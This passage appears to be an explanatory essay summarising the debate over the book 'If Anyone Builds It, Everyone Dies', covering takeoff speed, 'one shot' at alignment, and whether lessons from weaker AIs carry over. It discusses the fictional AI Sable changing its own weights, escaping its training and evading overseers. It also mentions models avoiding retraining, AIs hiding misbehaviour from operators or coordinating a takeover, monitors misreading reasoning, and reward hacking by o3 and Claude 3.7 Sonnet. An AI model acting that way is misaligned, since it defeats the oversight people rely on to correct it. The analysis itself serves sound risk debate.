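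The fullest reply came from Max Harms, a colleague of the authors at MIRI, in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025). Harms pointed out that Sable can't improve itself much until it has disempowered humanity. The authors wrote the story this way to show that their argument doesn't need an intelligence explosion. Harms also reviewed the book's main claims and found that several have nothing to do with takeoff speed, such as the claim that developers can't simply train an AI to be nice. The book's argument doesn't require a single dominant AI either, since the authors say the story could have been about thousands of superhuman AIs waiting for the right day to act.

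This was a good answer about self-improvement, and Collier largely accepted it. She said in the comments that several of her drafts had tried to distinguish foom, an intelligence explosion, fast takeoff and radical discontinuity. She had then chosen the most extreme formulation, which she now agreed was inaccurate. But she still thought the book's argument required "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the first AGI and earlier systems.

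The philosopher Will MacAskill also disputed the book's premise, which he said relies on a discontinuity in AI's abilities, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Mowshowitz answered that a story can contain a mild jump without the argument depending on one, and that AI has already made some such jumps.

### How big a jump is Sable?

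In the story, Galvanic's engineers leave Sable to think for sixteen hours overnight. Sable realizes that it wants new skills, that it can get them by changing its own weights (the numbers that determine how it thinks), and that it can get around its trained resistance to escaping. Collier saw this as an AI waking up with a completely new ability and desire.

A commenter on Harms's post replied that the desire wasn't new, because earlier models in the story had already thought about avoiding retraining. Sable's new strength comes from three technical advances. The commenter thought the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 involved about as many: training with tools and memory, training on hard problems with a scratchpad for reasoning, and large amounts of AI-generated data. By this account, Sable's jump is somewhat bigger than current trends suggest, but well within what could happen.

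Collier answered that no earlier model in the story could make itself smarter during training. The commenter agreed that this ability was new. By then they agreed about most of what Sable does, and much of their remaining dispute was over whether to call it discontinuous. Katja Grace's measure, which counts how many years of earlier progress a jump is worth, would have given them something more definite to argue about, but neither used it.

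Another commenter thought the argument could work without a jump in ability. In the story, Sable starts to think in a new way that makes it more capable and that its overseers can't follow. But oversight could fail without any gain in capability. If a model developed a sense of humor and started to use sarcasm in its reasoning, a monitoring program that can't recognize sarcasm might take its thoughts literally.

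### One shot at what?

Harms compared superintelligence to an asteroid detected so late that there is time for only one attempt to deflect it. Engineers have learned a great deal from earlier spaceflights that is relevant to the mission, but however similar it is to those flights, failure would be global, lethal and irreversible. Harms thought that Yudkowsky considers current alignment research relevant but insufficient.

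In reply to Collier's claim about gradual progress, Harms agreed that weaker AIs would give researchers useful practice, as a video game player gains experience from easy enemies before facing the hardest one, but he wouldn't call this having more than one shot. The book uses "it" to mean a misaligned superintelligence that *can* take over the world, so an AI that tries and fails doesn't qualify.

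Part of this disagreement is verbal, over what counts as a "shot" at alignment. Collier counts each generation of AI, while Harms counts only systems that could take over if they were misaligned. Both agree that people will learn from the failures of weaker systems and that nobody can retry after a successful takeover.

Collier then raised an objection that doesn't depend on the word. She doubted that every misaligned superintelligence could take over the world. The biologists she had spoken to were very sceptical that an AI could do the bioengineering in takeover stories without a long series of real experiments. She also thought no particular level of intelligence is enough for a takeover, because success depends on how people respond, including people working with other AIs. A wide range of systems could surpass human experts and still be unable to defeat humanity.

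Another commenter went further and denied that people would ever have to get any one system right on the first try. Without foom, AIs would gradually take on more responsibility, and developers would release imperfect models, watch them fail and fix the next ones. The commenter cited Sydney, the hostile persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023, as a problem that developers had fixed after release. They also compared the gradual rise of AI to that of genetically engineered humans, who might become smarter and richer over the generations until they ran the world, without any one person seizing power.

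According to this argument, errors would not become impossible to correct, because AI would not rapidly improve itself. The argument works if people can still reverse the process at a late stage. But the engineered humans in the analogy end up in charge, and if they had bad values, ordinary humans could no longer do much about it. Someone similarly replied that the point of no return might come long before AI visibly takes over, without any clear sign that it had passed.

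Mowshowitz also defended the "one shot" claim, but his version depends partly on the speed of progress, whereas Harms's would still hold if progress took a century. Mowshowitz allowed that sufficiently slow progress might give people more than one shot, but he thought that even the "slow" progress seen so far was too fast for that.

### Do the lessons carry over?

Collier and Harms both expect people to learn from weaker systems. How much this helps depends on how far those lessons apply to an AI that could win a conflict with humanity.

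Suppose the first generation of a new kind of AI would have a 50 percent chance of a fatal flaw if it were powerful enough to take over. Researchers study each generation and reduce the risk for the next. The table shows the risk that remains when an AI first becomes powerful enough to take over.

| Reduction in risk from studying each generation | Risk after 10 generations | Risk after 20 generations |
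|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.05% | 0.00005% |
| One twentieth | 30% | 18% |
| None | 50% | 50% |

Ten generations are plenty if the lessons carry over well, but extra generations make no difference if the lessons don't carry over at all. In the middle row, a more gradual takeoff helps but still leaves a risk that hardly anyone would accept. Harms's position is closest to this row, since he supports slowing AI down and expects some benefit from studying weaker systems.

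Harms gave one reason why the lessons might fail. An AI that can't take over has little reason to think about doing so, and may not. The first AI that could succeed might also be the first to put serious effort into scheming, even if its abilities had grown smoothly. Harms said this was hard to judge and that people he had heard from disagreed about it.

Collier thought the record so far was fairly encouraging. Developers had dealt with Sydney, and she believed they could fix most other bad behavior with current techniques if they made it a priority. Someone answered with the example of reward hacking, in which a model cheats to get a high score instead of doing the task. Companies knew that several models did this, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but couldn't fix it before releasing them. The same person didn't think these cases had been extremely hard, and was unsure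 whether they were a good guide to more dangerous ones.

Neither side's examples include an AI that could have taken over the world, so they can't show which row of the table is right. This is a bigger problem for the book than for Collier, because she claims only that people *might* be fine if progress is gradual. She said the book's case was perhaps plausible without a radical discontinuity, but that she couldn't see how it could be certain. Harms agreed that the book doesn't prove that superintelligence would kill everyone, and said he had read it as an argument for that conclusion rather than a watertight proof.

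Critics said the argument for catastrophe needed a sudden jump, and defenders denied it. Both can be right, because the critics often meant the argument that catastrophe is inevitable, while the defenders often meant the argument that it is likely.

### Would people use the time?

Yudkowsky once expected AI to pass from the level of a village idiot to that of Einstein in almost no time. Collier counts the years AI has since spent between those levels as evidence against him. In a response that Mowshowitz quotes, Jeffrey Ladish agreed with her that this prediction had turned out "quite wrong", though he thought she had otherwise misunderstood the authors. Ladish suggested that AIs not yet strongly superhuman might help with alignment research. Mowshowitz called the extra time a major source of hope, though he expected it to last years, not decades.

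MIRI's *The Problem* argues that AI is unlikely to stay for long at the level of the best human scientists. Making an AI larger can be as simple as connecting more chips, whereas human brains could not easily grow because babies' heads have to fit through the birth canal.

Extra years help only if people use them. Christiano had written that AI would probably have everyone "freaking out" before it became incredibly powerful. In Yudkowsky and Christiano's discussion, Yudkowsky compared this prediction with the response to Covid. Governments had let drug regulators keep working at a leisurely pace, and once rich countries had most of their vaccines, nobody scrambled to build more factories. He thought that people who worry about AI enjoy imagining a crisis in which everyone else suddenly acts as they would. He noted that this point wasn't about hard or soft takeoff as such.

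He expected people to misread the warnings as well. An early AI that partly understands its situation might avoid doing things that its operators would notice and dislike. The operators would most likely be pleased that it had learned to behave. He thought that if one group became alarmed and stopped, another would carry on.

Gradual progress can also make AI harder to stop. One commenter on Harms's post argued that little of the stock market's value had depended on AI five years earlier. In 2025, another put the share at more than 10 percent of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and expected a ban on further development to cause a market crash. If that share keeps growing, governments will have more evidence of danger each year, but acting on it will also become more expensive.

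Collier drew a different lesson from "AI 2027", which describes several years in which people could still have changed course. She wrote that humanity fails in that scenario for plausible human reasons, not because success was impossible. Yudkowsky thinks such failures are predictable. They disagree here about how companies and governments would act, so someone could expect gradual progress, as Christiano does, and still expect people to waste the time it gives them.
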